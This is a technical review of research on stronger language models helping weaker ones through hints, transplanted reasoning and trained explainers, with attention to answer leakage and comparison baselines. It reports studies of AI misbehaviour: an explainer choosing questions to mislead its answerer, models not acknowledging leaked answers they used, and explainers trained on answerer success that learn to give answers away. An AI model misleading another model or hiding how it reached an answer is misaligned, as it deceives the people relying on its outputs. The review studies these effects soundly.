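Wang and colleagues paired five small models with three large ones and tested them on mathematics, graduate-level knowledge and commonsense puzzles about crimes. The average gain was 3.0 points. Averaged over the large models, scores improved in 12 of the 15 combinations of small model and subject, by up to 8 points. On average, the large model's words made up 18.4% of the final text.

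In the main test, however, the large models were hardly stronger. Wang and colleagues stopped every model after 512 tokens, and large reasoning models often need far more than that to reach an answer. With this limit, Qwen3-14B scored 1.8% on the mathematics problems, while the small Qwen3-8B-Base scored 43.6%. With help from Qwen3-14B, the small model reached 46.6%. This shows that a model can contribute useful fragments even when it has too few tokens to finish, but not how much of a stronger model's ability is passed on to the weaker one.

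A limit of 2,048 tokens gives a better comparison. Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4% alone, Qwen3-14B scored 45.0% alone, and the two together scored 51.2%. Qwen3-1.7B reached 51.4% with Qwen3-32B, which scored 49.4% alone. The share of the gap closed is (51.4 − 45.4)/(49.4 − 45.4) = 1.5. A share this far above 1 suggests either that the two models make different mistakes or that the limit still lowers the larger model's score.

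On the crime puzzles, the method often lowered accuracy. In the worst case, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 53.1% to 38.2% when the trained classifier chose between the small model's continuations and those of a 70B model. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base lost accuracy when Wang and colleagues inserted the large model's segments often and without this choosing step. For weaker models, however, the step sometimes rejected segments that would have helped.

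### A complete chain of reasoning

In the most extreme case, the answerer receives all of the explainer's reasoning. This is easy to test with reasoning models because they write their working in a separate thinking section before they answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took the text from one model's thinking section and put it in another's, so the second model answered as if the reasoning were its own.

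To avoid leaking the answer, Pal and colleagues had a third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, remove every sentence that directly stated the final answer or result and leave the rest unchanged.

The experiments used five models: a 1.5B model from Nvidia, OpenThinker-7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two 32B models, QwQ and DAPO. The main test was 100 items from MedCalc-Bench, each of which asks the model to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. The accuracies below are in percent, so each point is one item. Bold marks results where a model read its own reasoning, also with stated answers removed.

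| Answerer | No reasoning | From 1.5B | From 7B | From 20B | From QwQ-32B | From DAPO-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 10 | **14** | 21 | 26 | 34 | 31 |
| 7B | 18 | 15 | **24** | 44 | 37 | 40 |
| 20B | 45 | 24 | 26 | **43** | 39 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 30 | 26 | 40 | **38** | 40 |
| DAPO-32B | 38 | 34 | 25 | 44 | 37 | **41** |

Reasoning from the three larger models raised the scores of both small models substantially, from 14% to 26–34% for the 1.5B model and from 24% to 37–44% for the 7B model. But the 20B model fell from 43% to 24% when it was given the 1.5B model's reasoning, while it scored 45% with an empty thinking section.

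Scores barely changed on the second test, Instruction Induction. A model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the instruction that connects them, and an automatic measure scores how closely its wording matches the correct instruction. The 1.5B model went from 0.58 with its own reasoning to at most 0.60. With no reasoning at all, the five models scored between 0.53 and 0.57, so the larger ones had little extra to pass on. The 7B model rose more, from 0.46 to as much as 0.58, but most of that rise only recovers what it lost when sentences were removed from its reasoning, since it scored 0.56 with its own reasoning whole.

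A model that answers better doesn't necessarily write more useful reasoning. Pal and colleagues trained two further models on MedCalc-Bench and passed their reasoning to the same five answerers. Training raised a Llama model's own accuracy from 12% to 45%, and the answerers' average accuracy with its reasoning rose from 25% to 44%. Training also raised a DeepSeek model's own accuracy, from 11% to 18%, but the answerers' average with its reasoning barely changed, going from 30% to 29%.

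Human ratings of clarity were also a poor predictor of how much the reasoning helped. Fifteen researchers rated DAPO's reasoning more than a point clearer than the 20B model's on a five-point scale, but the five answerers averaged 38% with DAPO's reasoning and 39% with the 20B model's.

### Understanding or copying

With reasoning from the 20B model, the 7B model's score rose from 24% to 44%, while the 20B model itself scored 43%. The share of the gap closed is (44 − 24)/(43 − 24) = 1.05. The one-point lead is well within chance, but the 7B model appears to have closed the whole gap. With reasoning from the two 32B models, the shares were 0.93 and 0.94. These scores alone don't show that the 7B model understood the larger models' reasoning.

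Pal and colleagues also ran the test with the answers left in the reasoning. The 7B model scored 40% with reasoning from each of the three larger models, about the same as without the answers, so copying a stated answer doesn't explain its results. The 1.5B model did depend on stated answers, scoring between 38% and 41% with them and 7 to 13 points lower when o4-mini removed them.

But an answerer can follow reasoning to its end without understanding it. For example, a question might ask for a patient's body mass index, and the reasoning might include the step "divide 70 by 1.75 squared". That step doesn't state the answer, so it might not be removed. The answerer then only has to do the arithmetic, without knowing the formula or finding the right numbers in the notes.

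The table fits this reading. With the 7B model's reasoning, every answerer from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 21% and 26%, and the 7B model itself scored 24%. With QwQ's reasoning, all but the smallest scored between 37% and 39%. In most of the table, accuracy depends on which model wrote the reasoning and hardly varies with the answerer. An answerer that understood the problem should sometimes have caught a mistake, but the larger ones seldom seem to have done so. They followed the 1.5B model's reasoning a little less, though it still made all of them less accurate.

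Agreement between models supports the same conclusion. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline and up to 66% of the time when they shared reasoning. Average accuracy never exceeded 41%, so when agreement reached 66%, the two models must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least a quarter of the comparisons.

Closing a large share of the gap therefore shows that the 7B model can carry out a calculation once another model has set it up. To test for understanding, a researcher could give it a new patient case that needs the same formula, without any reasoning to read. The model's own account of how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for this test. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models that used a leaked answer acknowledged it only 1–3% of the time, while accuracy rose as high as 87%.

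Weaker models also often fall short of complete recovery. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave each of ten models mathematics problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning and let it continue. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all ten had found too hard.

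On each model's own list of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer. Some models even rejected that answer and continued with incorrect reasoning. Pairing a model with the stronger model whose reasoning it had learned from in training didn't help either. Success rates were higher on programming, up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but most of the partial solutions there already contained the answers.

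The results probably differ from those on MedCalc-Bench because a full chain of reasoning about a clinical formula leaves the answerer only arithmetic, while half of a solution to a hard mathematics problem leaves the other half, which may be just as far beyond the answerer's ability as the first. Li and Goyal also tested only problems that the models usually failed, while Pal and colleagues averaged over easy and hard items.

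### Choosing a form and counting its cost

Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, varied the amount of help while keeping the models and questions the same. They gave a 3B Llama model the first part of a 70B Llama model's response as a hint, then had it write its own response. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy began to rise with the shortest hints. On two sets of programming tasks, hints shorter than about 40% of the response gave no reliable gain. Perhaps the method is already clear from the opening lines of a mathematical solution but not from those of a program.

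On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small model needed no hint for about 80% of the questions. For the rest, the shortest hint that worked varied by question, from 10% to 90% of the full response.

The studies use different models and questions, so they support only a rough guide to which form to try first:

| Form | Questions it suits | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background, such as an analogy | The answerer can reason but lacks a concept | One short text per concept, possibly reusable |
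| Next-step hints | Long problems on which the answerer gets stuck partway | Several exchanges per problem, and human time if people check the hints |
| Short segments | Multi-step problems where the answerer makes occasional slips | Both models have to run side by side |
| Complete reasoning | Calculations that are hard to set up but easy to finish | The explainer's full response |

The computation needed for hints varies widely with the difficulty of the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the 7B answerer, Qwen3-Max wrote about 52 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, and the answerer got 16 more of the 198 questions right. On AIME, it wrote about 6,100 tokens per problem, and the answerer got one more of the 30 problems right. In Hossain and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's hints were about 200 to 240 tokens per problem, but the answerer took two to three times as long, not counting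 the work of the people who rewrote the hints.

Some of this help can be stored. Zhang and colleagues' main method records how Qwen3-Max's feedback changes the answerer's internal activity and applies the same change when the answerer reaches a similar point in a new problem. Building these records for three answerers cost about $53 in Qwen3-Max fees, while one round of live feedback on all five tests cost about $7. The 7B answerer scored 45.5% on GPQA Diamond with stored corrections and 47.0% with live feedback.

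A user who only wants right answers should also compare the cost of a hint with the cost of letting the stronger model answer. Dong and colleagues derive the condition for a question that the small model can't answer alone. Let $L$ be the length of the large model's full response, $n$ the length of the hint, $q$ the length of the question and $a$ the length of the small model's response, all in tokens. If the large model charges $P$ per token it writes, and the small model charges $p_{\text{in}}$ per token it reads and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token it writes, the hint costs no more when

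$$(L - n)\,P \;\geq\; (q + n)\,p_{\text{in}} + a\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The left side is the saving from stopping the large model early, and the right side is the cost of running the small one. Suppose the question has 100 tokens, the hint 120, and each model's full response 400. If the small model's input and output tokens cost the same, the hint saves money once the large model's tokens cost about 2.2 times as much as the small model's. With a complete chain of reasoning, $n$ equals $L$, so the left side is zero and using both models always costs more than letting the large model answer alone. A complete chain is worth paying for only when the small model must give the answer.

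## Deciding when to explain, and for which model

Explaining every question takes the most effort and does not always help the most. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 did better on ARC with no help than with Claude's analogies. An explainer that could identify which questions need help would save effort and turn fewer right answers into wrong ones. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this idea in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*

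### A limited number of explanations

Saha and colleagues cap the percentage of test questions that the explainer may explain. They call this cap the intervention budget and raise it from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. On the remaining questions, the answerer writes its own explanation before answering, so the 0% condition is chain-of-thought prompting. The two prompts differ only in which model wrote the explanation, which makes the comparison cleaner than in the analogy experiment, where the prompts also had different wording.

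The experiments used the GSM8K word problems and two other benchmarks. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options.

On StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, the explainer gives facts or reasoning without the final answer, and the researchers read up to 100 explanations to check that none stated the answer. A full GSM8K solution always ends in the answer, so on that dataset the explainer gives only the first step. For example, if Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, the explainer gives 48/2 = 24, and the answerer still has to add the two months.

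These safeguards stop an explanation from stating the answer but not from implying it. In one worked example for CommonsenseQA, the question is what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing. The explanation supports "bloody mess" and rules out the other four options one by one. A model that reads an explanation like this needs little common sense of its own to answer the question.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the answerer received an explanation for every question. "Alone" means that the model wrote its own.

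| Benchmark and models | Weaker, alone | Weaker, with stronger's explanations | Weaker, with human explanations | Stronger, alone | Stronger, with weaker's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA, Flan-T5-Large and XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| StrategyQA, LLaMA-7B and 65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5-Large and XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
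| GSM8K, LLaMA-7B and 13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.5 | 14.3 |

In every row, the stronger model's explanations raised the score and the weaker model's lowered it. LLaMA-7B's gain of about eight points on StrategyQA is statistically significant (p = 0.01). Judging by the explainers' own scores on the same tests, the share of the gap between the weaker and stronger models that the explanations closed ranges from 0.39 on GSM8K to 0.65 on CommonsenseQA, and is about half on StrategyQA.

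Human explanations helped much more than Flan-T5-XL's, but the comparison was uneven. The human explanations came with the datasets and were written by people who knew the right answers. Flan-T5-XL gets almost a third of the StrategyQA questions wrong, and its explanations for those questions will often support a wrong answer.

On StrategyQA, swapping which model explains and which answers barely changes accuracy. LLaMA-7B scores 69.4% with the larger model's explanations, and LLaMA-65B scores 69.1% with the smaller one's. Accuracy depends more on which model explains on CommonsenseQA, where explanations go through the options, and more on which one answers on GSM8K, where the answering model gets only one step. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ between benchmarks, but it fits Pal and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends mostly on the explaining model when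 the answering model gets a full chain of reasoning.

### Choosing questions by expected utility

In those results, the explainer either explained everything or explained questions at random. Saha and colleagues then had it choose, in four steps:

1. The explainer sees a few examples of how the answerer responded to questions, both with its own explanations and with the explainer's.
2. For a new question, the explainer imitates the answerer working alone. The probability it gives to the correct answer is the expected confidence without help, $\hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$.
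3. The explainer imitates the answerer again, this time with its own explanation already in place. This gives the expected confidence with help, $\hat{c}_{\text{post}}$.
4. It ranks all the questions by the difference and explains those at the top until the budget runs out.

The difference is the expected utility of explaining:

$$\hat{U} = \hat{c}_{\text{post}} - \hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$$

Suppose the explainer predicts that its help will change the answerer's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 on one question, from 0.85 to 0.9 on a second and from 0.7 to 0.4 on a third. The utility of helping is the predicted change in confidence, so the utilities are 0.5, 0.05 and −0.3. The explainer should start with the first question and not help with the third.

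The budget counts only the explanations that reach the answerer. The explainer must write an explanation for every question before $\hat{c}_{\text{post}}$ can be estimated, so the method reduces the number of explanations the answerer processes but not the explainer's computation.

The next table compares ways of choosing which StrategyQA questions to explain, with Flan-T5-XL explaining to Flan-T5-Large. Flan-T5-Large's accuracy is 58.5% with no questions explained and about 63% with all of them explained, whichever method is used. The scores are consistent with averages of three runs on 229 questions, so one percentage point would be about two questions.

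| How the explainer chooses | Uses correct answers? | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | No | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| Highest expected utility | Yes | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| Highest measured utility | Yes | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Highest expected utility | No | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Lowest answerer confidence | No | 61.1 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 63.5 |

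When the explainer chooses questions by expected utility, using the correct answers, the weaker model's accuracy peaks at 71% with 40% of the questions explained, then falls to 63% with all of them explained. This looks like strong evidence that explaining a well-chosen subset of questions works better than explaining every one.

But the explainer uses the answer key to choose which questions to explain, and no such key exists for questions whose answers are unknown. When the explainer's reasoning is wrong, its explanation gets a low utility when scored against the key, so the explainer withholds it. The answerer's 71% is higher than the 68% that Flan-T5-XL scores by itself, which is hard to attribute to the explanations alone. The effect is clearer with "measured utility", which uses the answerer's actual confidence with and without each explanation. The ranking can then pick out the questions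 where an explanation corrects the answer, and accuracy passes 80%.

### Choosing without the answer key

Without the answer key, the explainer treats its own answer as correct. If that answer is "yes" and is wrong, the explainer still rates an explanation as useful when it moves the answerer towards "yes". Accuracy no longer peaks at the 40% budget, and stays between 62% and 63% at every budget from 20% up.

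In this version, Saha and colleagues report improvements of up to two points for Flan-T5 and up to five for LLaMA, but the first figure is measured against random choice and the second against no help. At the 20% budget, Flan-T5-Large gains 1.9 points over random choice and 3.8 over no help, while LLaMA-7B gains 3.9 over random choice and 5.1 over no help.

Choosing the right questions to explain can still reduce the number of explanations needed. With a fifth of the questions explained, Flan-T5-Large gets most of the 4.5 points it gains when all are explained, and LLaMA-7B gets about 60% of its 8.3 points. But a simpler rule, explaining the questions on which the answerer is least confident, may work as well. With this rule, Flan-T5-Large scored 65.1% at a 60% budget, higher than it scored with expected utility at any budget without the answer key. The rule is therefore a useful comparison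 for more complicated selection methods.

The answer key also matters when a weaker model explains to a stronger one. Saha and colleagues found that Flan-T5-Large could raise the larger model's accuracy from 68.1% to 72.6% by explaining 60% of the questions, and concluded that weaker models can teach stronger ones. But the smaller model had the correct answers when it chose those questions, which a weak supervisor in the sense of Burns and colleagues does not have.

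Later work has tried to predict the answerer's behaviour more directly. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trains a model to predict whether a student will answer a tutor's next question correctly, and uses that prediction to judge candidate tutor messages. Given one correct and one incorrect student response, the model gives the correct one the higher probability about 76% of the time. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), the explainer reads the reasoning in a single answer step by step and chooses whether to wait or intervene.

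### Turning the method against the answerer

Saha and colleagues also reversed the ranking, so that the explainer started with the questions where its explanations were expected to do the most harm. Flan-T5-Large's accuracy fell to 53.0% with 20% of the questions explained and to 50.8%, about chance for yes/no questions, with 60% explained. It returned to about 62% with every question explained.

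The choice of questions caused the fall. The explainer was writing its ordinary explanations, although the paper's abstract attributes the fall to intentional misleading.

Deliberately false explanations had a much smaller effect. In that test, the explainer saw examples with wrong answers and altered facts, such as strawberries growing high up on a tree, and wrote similar explanations. With 20% to 80% of the questions explained, the answerer scored one to three points lower than with honest explanations, but at least eight points higher than with none. Using expected utility probably screened out many of the worst explanations. But even when every question was explained, accuracy was nearly the same with false explanations (62.7%) as with honest ones (63.0%), so the false examples may not have made the explainer much more misleading.

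A reviewer who only checked explanations for false statements could therefore miss the more damaging of the two attacks. Comparing the answerer's accuracy on the explained questions with and without the explanations would reveal it.

### Fitting the explanation to the answerer

An explainer can also adapt its explanations to the answerer, which Saha and colleagues call personalization. They gave the explainer examples of human explanations that had turned the answerer's wrong answers into right ones, alongside the answerer's own failed explanations. They gave the comparison explainer randomly chosen human explanations.

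When LLaMA-65B explained 20% of the questions to LLaMA-7B, personalization raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.0% (2.4 points before rounding), which could easily be chance (p = 0.09). When the explainer covered all the questions, personalization made a difference of 0.1 points for LLaMA-7B and lowered Flan-T5-Large's accuracy by 0.2 points. If personalized explanations were better in general, they should also help when every question is explained.

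The personalized explanations tended to be shorter and more direct, which may bring them closer to stating the answer. For example, one question is whether Planned Parenthood can tell your university that you have herpes. Given the ordinary explanation, which describes the organization and the disease, LLaMA-7B wrongly answers yes. The personalized explanation adds that the organization has no access to your medical records. This claim is doubtful for the organization's own patients, but it nearly gives the model the correct answer, "no".

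Newer models seem able to work out what a learner is missing, at least in a simple setting. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave models a map of points connected by one-way links and the route a simulated learner had taken to collect rewards. The learner knew only some of the links, and the model could reveal one more. Most models chose as if they had inferred from the route which links the learner lacked. Asking them to first list three links the learner lacked did not reliably improve their choices, although a similar exercise had helped people. Prompting the explainer to think about the answerer first may therefore add nothing.

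### New questions without explanations

An explanation for one question might also help a model answer later questions. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, tested this by giving a student model explanations during training and withholding them at test time to avoid leaking the test answers. But they measured how well the student imitated its teacher, rather than how often the student answered correctly.

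Saha and colleagues measured accuracy instead, without changing the answerer's parameters. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B explained two more StrategyQA questions, which were added to LLaMA-7B's prompt as worked examples. LLaMA-7B then answered new questions without help. Its accuracy rose from about 55% to 61.6%. When the examples had answers but no explanations, accuracy peaked at 59% and ended at 57.9%. When LLaMA-7B wrote the explanations itself, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 53.9%.

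This is lasting transfer because the improvement carries over to unexplained questions, but only while the examples stay in the prompt. The improvement is also modest, since LLaMA-7B already scored 61.1% with human-written examples. LLaMA-65B's explanations could replace the human ones but did not clearly improve on them.

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, object that an answerer helped on the test question itself may not have learned anything general. The objection applies to most of Saha and colleagues' experiments, though not to this one. Zhao and colleagues tested only worked examples. Their explainers received questions with answers and explained how to reach those answers, and the answerers read five such examples before answering new medical exam questions.

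The strongest model's explanations were often not the most helpful. Four of the five models tested did best with examples they had explained themselves. Llama2-7B, for example, scored 30.6% with its own explanations and 18.1% with GPT-3.5's, which is worse than guessing among four options. The exception was Microsoft's Phi3-mini, which did slightly better with GPT-3.5's explanations.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with the idea, from research on human memory, that people recall something more easily when the situation resembles the one in which they learned it. A model may likewise reason better from examples that resemble its training text, and its own explanations probably do. As evidence, they found that answerers tended to score higher when an explainer's wording overlapped more with the answerer's own.

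To test whether the resemblance itself helps, they trained explainers on the answerer's explanations of 500 other questions. They call this Teach-Back, after the medical practice in which patients repeat advice in their own words and the clinician adjusts the explanation. With examples from Mistral-7B trained on Phi3-mini's explanations, Phi3-mini's score rose from 54.4% to 59.3%, above the 57.7% it got with GPT-3.5's examples. With examples from Mistral-7B trained on GPT-3.5's explanations, GPT-3.5 scored about five points higher than with human-written examples.

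In both cases the explainer was the weaker model on these questions, so it probably wasn't supplying medical knowledge that the answerer lacked. This fits another result, in which GPT-3.5 scored 59.6% on the exam questions when its examples explained right answers and 59.4% when they explained wrong ones. Perhaps such examples mainly show the answerer how to lay out its reasoning. Teach-Back's success also depends on the explainer, and Llama2-7B was less effective in that role. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with the answerer's own explanations, which need no second model.

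### Training explainers on the answerer's success

More recent work trains the explainer with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, depends on how well the answerer performs when given the explanation.

The obvious danger is that the explainer learns to give the answer away. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured this with a 7B explainer and an 8B answerer that talked through mathematics problems. Their reward is

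$$r = s - \lambda(1 - a)$$

where $s$ is the answerer's success rate after the conversation, $a$ is 1 if automatic judges accept the explainer's conduct and 0 if they do not, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a conversation that leaks the answer and brings 90% success earns 0.4, less than an acceptable one that brings 50%.

| Explainer | Answerer's gain (points) | Conversations that leak the solution (%) |
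| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Training without a penalty produces the largest gain of the four, but the explainer leaks the answer in nine out of ten conversations. With the strictest penalty in the table, leaks are rare and the gain is still almost twice that of the untrained explainer. Training on the answerer's success can therefore do more than teach the explainer to leak answers, but a reported gain is of little use without the leak rate.

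In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blocked leaks instead of penalizing them. An automatic check stopped every message that contained the final answer from reaching the answerer. They also simulated answerers with different preferences, such as one worked step at a time or a comparison of two approaches, and blocked messages that did not suit the answerer. They used Qwen3-8B as the explainer and Qwen3-1.7B as the answerer on 528 mathematics problems.

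The answerer solved 36% of the problems unaided, 48.6% with the untrained explainer and 69.0% with the trained one. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much better at math, as the explainer, it solved 70.1%. Learning to satisfy the artificial preferences accounts for only part of the improvement, because an answerer without any preference also improved, from 53.2% with the untrained explainer to 76.2% with the trained one. But the check allowed partial solutions and intermediate calculations, so the trained explainer may often have left the answerer with only an easy last step.

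The trained explainer also helped models it had not trained with. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.5% with the trained explainer and 37.5% with the untrained one, while Gemma-3-1B scored 21.7% and 14.3%. When Xu and colleagues tried six fixed teaching strategies on Gemma, Llama and Qwen answerers, much the same strategies worked best for all three. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that answerers do best with explanations like their own. Perhaps style matters more in worked examples, which the answerer imitates, than in help with the question at hand, where content matters more.

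None of these gains shows lasting transfer, because the answerer tries the same problem again with the conversation still in its prompt. The same limit applies to *RLAD* (2025), in which one model writes short summaries of useful ideas for a problem and earns a reward when another model uses them to solve it. *RoDeL* (2026) instead uses extra parameters to store what the explainer writes about a document, and rewards the explainer based on the answerer's score on questions about that document.

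*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) comes closer to a test of lasting transfer. Its 7B explainer receives each problem with its solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. The reward rises with the probability that a student model gives to the solution after reading the explanation. It falls when the explanation contains steps that the student would consider unlikely from the question alone, which discourages the explainer from just repeating the solution. The researchers then train answerers on the explanations and test them on other problems with no explanation in the prompt.

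After this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33.3% to 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 37.8% after training on edited reasoning from much larger models. The same 7B explainer also improved a 32B answerer from 49.0% to 59.6%. Because the explainer was given the solutions, these gains show that it can explain well, but not that it could have solved the problems.

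## Comparison conditions and answer leakage

An answerer that gets an explanation also gets a longer prompt, different instructions, the name of a topic and sometimes the answer. Any of these can raise its score. To find out which one did, a tester can run the same questions under several conditions:

| Condition | What the answerer gets | If the real explanation does better, the gain is not just from |
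| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | The question and options | What the answerer can do by answering directly |
| Chain-of-thought | The same, plus a request to reason first | Writing out reasoning |
| Blank explanation | The explanation prompt with nothing in the explanation's place | The wording of the prompt |
| Concept name alone | The explanation prompt with only a term, such as "thermal equilibrium" | Knowing the topic |
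| Unrelated text | The explanation prompt with an equally long text about something else | Having more text before the answer |
| Equal or weaker explainer | An explanation by the answerer itself or by a model no better than it | Having any explanation of that kind |
| Bare answer | The option the explainer chose, without reasons | Copying the explainer's answer |

Suppose an answerer scores 40% zero-shot, 44% with a blank explanation, 47% with the concept name, 51% with a weaker model's explanation and 55% with the stronger model's. Of the 15-point gain, four points come from the change in prompt wording, three from the topic, four from having any explanation and four from the stronger explainer. This breakdown is rough because the effects may not be additive.

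The comparison is valid only if the answerer has the same chance to reason in each condition. Pal and colleagues, for example, left a model's thinking section empty, which removed its own reasoning along with the explanation. Their empty condition is therefore closer to zero-shot prompting than to a blank explanation.

Using unrelated text as a comparison needs some care, because even meaningless text can improve a model's answers. A model does some computation for every token in its prompt, so filler gives it more computation before it answers. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler such as rows of dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. The filler helped only when it came after the question rather than before it, so the unrelated text has to go exactly where the explanation would.

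Other filler makes answers worse. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of words such as animals or fruits cut a model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero. Almost any explanation would look helpful compared with filler like this. It is safer to compare explanations with several kinds of text, including ordinary prose such as an analogy written for a different question.

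Length alone often does not improve answers. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that wordier reasoning typically added one to four points. The benefit grew when placeholders replaced all the numbers in the reasoning, while filler of the same length gave no benefit.

### What the analogy experiment compared

Yuan and colleagues used the zero-shot and chain-of-thought baselines, and on ARC they also had the answerers write their own analogies. They did not test a blank explanation, the concept name alone, unrelated text or the bare answer.

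The analogy prompt adds the analogy, a remark about a teacher and a request to use the explanation. It also opens with a line that neither baseline prompt has, "You need to select an answer for a question." This instruction could help by itself, especially with weak models that don't reliably pick an option. A single added line had already made a large difference to Vicuna-13B.

No condition combines the analogy with a request for reasoning, which makes the comparison with chain-of-thought hard to interpret. If the answering models read the analogy and answered without writing out their reasoning, the comparison put the analogies at a disadvantage, because only the chain-of-thought condition included written reasoning. If the request to use the explanation led the models to reason in writing, part of the gain is due to chain-of-thought. The length of their replies would show which happened.

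The concept is also a hint, and putting its name alone in the analogy prompt would show how much it helps.

The comparison between the three explainers is cleaner, because they all wrote about the same concepts and their analogies went into the same prompt. On average, the six answerers scored 8.1 points above zero-shot on ARC with GPT-4's analogies, and 5.9 points above it with either Claude's or Mixtral's. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore did not require GPT-4 as the explainer, and some or all of that part could come from the prompt's wording or the concept. On GPQA, the gains were 3.9 points with GPT-4's analogies, 2.1 with Claude's and 1.3 with Mixtral's. GPT-4's analogies added about two points over the other explainers' on each benchmark.

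### How an explanation gives the answer away

Answer leakage means an explanation states or nearly states the answer, so the answerer only has to copy it. Suppose the question is which process makes a puddle disappear on a sunny day: (A) condensation, (B) evaporation, (C) melting or (D) freezing. The first three explanations below leak the answer in different ways, and the last one doesn't.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the answerer still has to do |
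| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer stated | "The puddle disappears through evaporation, like dancers leaving a crowded floor." | Find the matching option |
| Answer implied by elimination | "Condensation turns gas into liquid, melting turns solid into liquid, and freezing turns liquid into solid." | Pick the option that is left |
| Concept identical to an option | "Evaporation is like dancers leaving a crowded floor one by one." | Notice that only one option appears in the text |
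| No leak | "Molecules in a liquid are like dancers on a crowded floor. The fastest ones near the edge can break away." | Connect this to the puddle and know what the process is called |

There is no sharp line between helping and leaking, since any useful explanation makes the right answer more likely. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a workable test, in which an explanation leaks if a reader can tell the answer from it without seeing the question. With a small language model as the reader, they estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They do not consider leaky explanations bad. People naturally include the conclusion when they explain something, but this makes it hard to measure what the rest of the explanation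 contributes.

Multiple-choice questions also require a baseline for the reader, because the options alone can give clues. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a check in which a reader answers without seeing the question, first from the options alone and then from the options and a hint. If the hint raises accuracy much, it is leaking the answer. The researchers also read 100 of their hints and found none that revealed the answer.

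### Remedies and what they miss

One way to reduce leakage is to give the explainer less information. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), explainers that had neither the answer nor a worked solution leaked less than explainers that had either. But a strong explainer that sees the question can often work out the answer. Yuan and colleagues prevented this by also withholding the question, but the concept it explains can still be identical to an answer option. A tester can at least count the questions where this happens and report results that exclude them.

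Another remedy is to delete stated answers from the explanations, as Pal and colleagues did with o4-mini. By design, this leaves in reasoning that rules out other answers and calculations that are almost finished. It also can't remove encoded answers. For example, Pruthi and colleagues describe an explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the answer is 0 and the second if it is 1.

Automatic detectors can miss even stated answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, checked theirs against sentences they had labelled by hand. Search rules found 74% of the stated answers in mathematical reasoning, and a language model found 71% in reasoning about law-school logic puzzles. A search for the exact answer is weaker still, because it misses paraphrases and answers implied by ruling out the alternatives. *Simulating Student-Tutor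 Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports leakage close to zero for most languages, but it used such a search, so the result is little evidence about implied answers. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) instead has a language model judge whether hints reveal too much. This can catch implied answers, but the results depend on how strict that model is.

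Leaked answers can change which explainer looks best. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models by how often parts of their reasoning led small models to the right answer. When they excluded the parts with a detected answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth place in mathematics and from second to ninth on GPQA.

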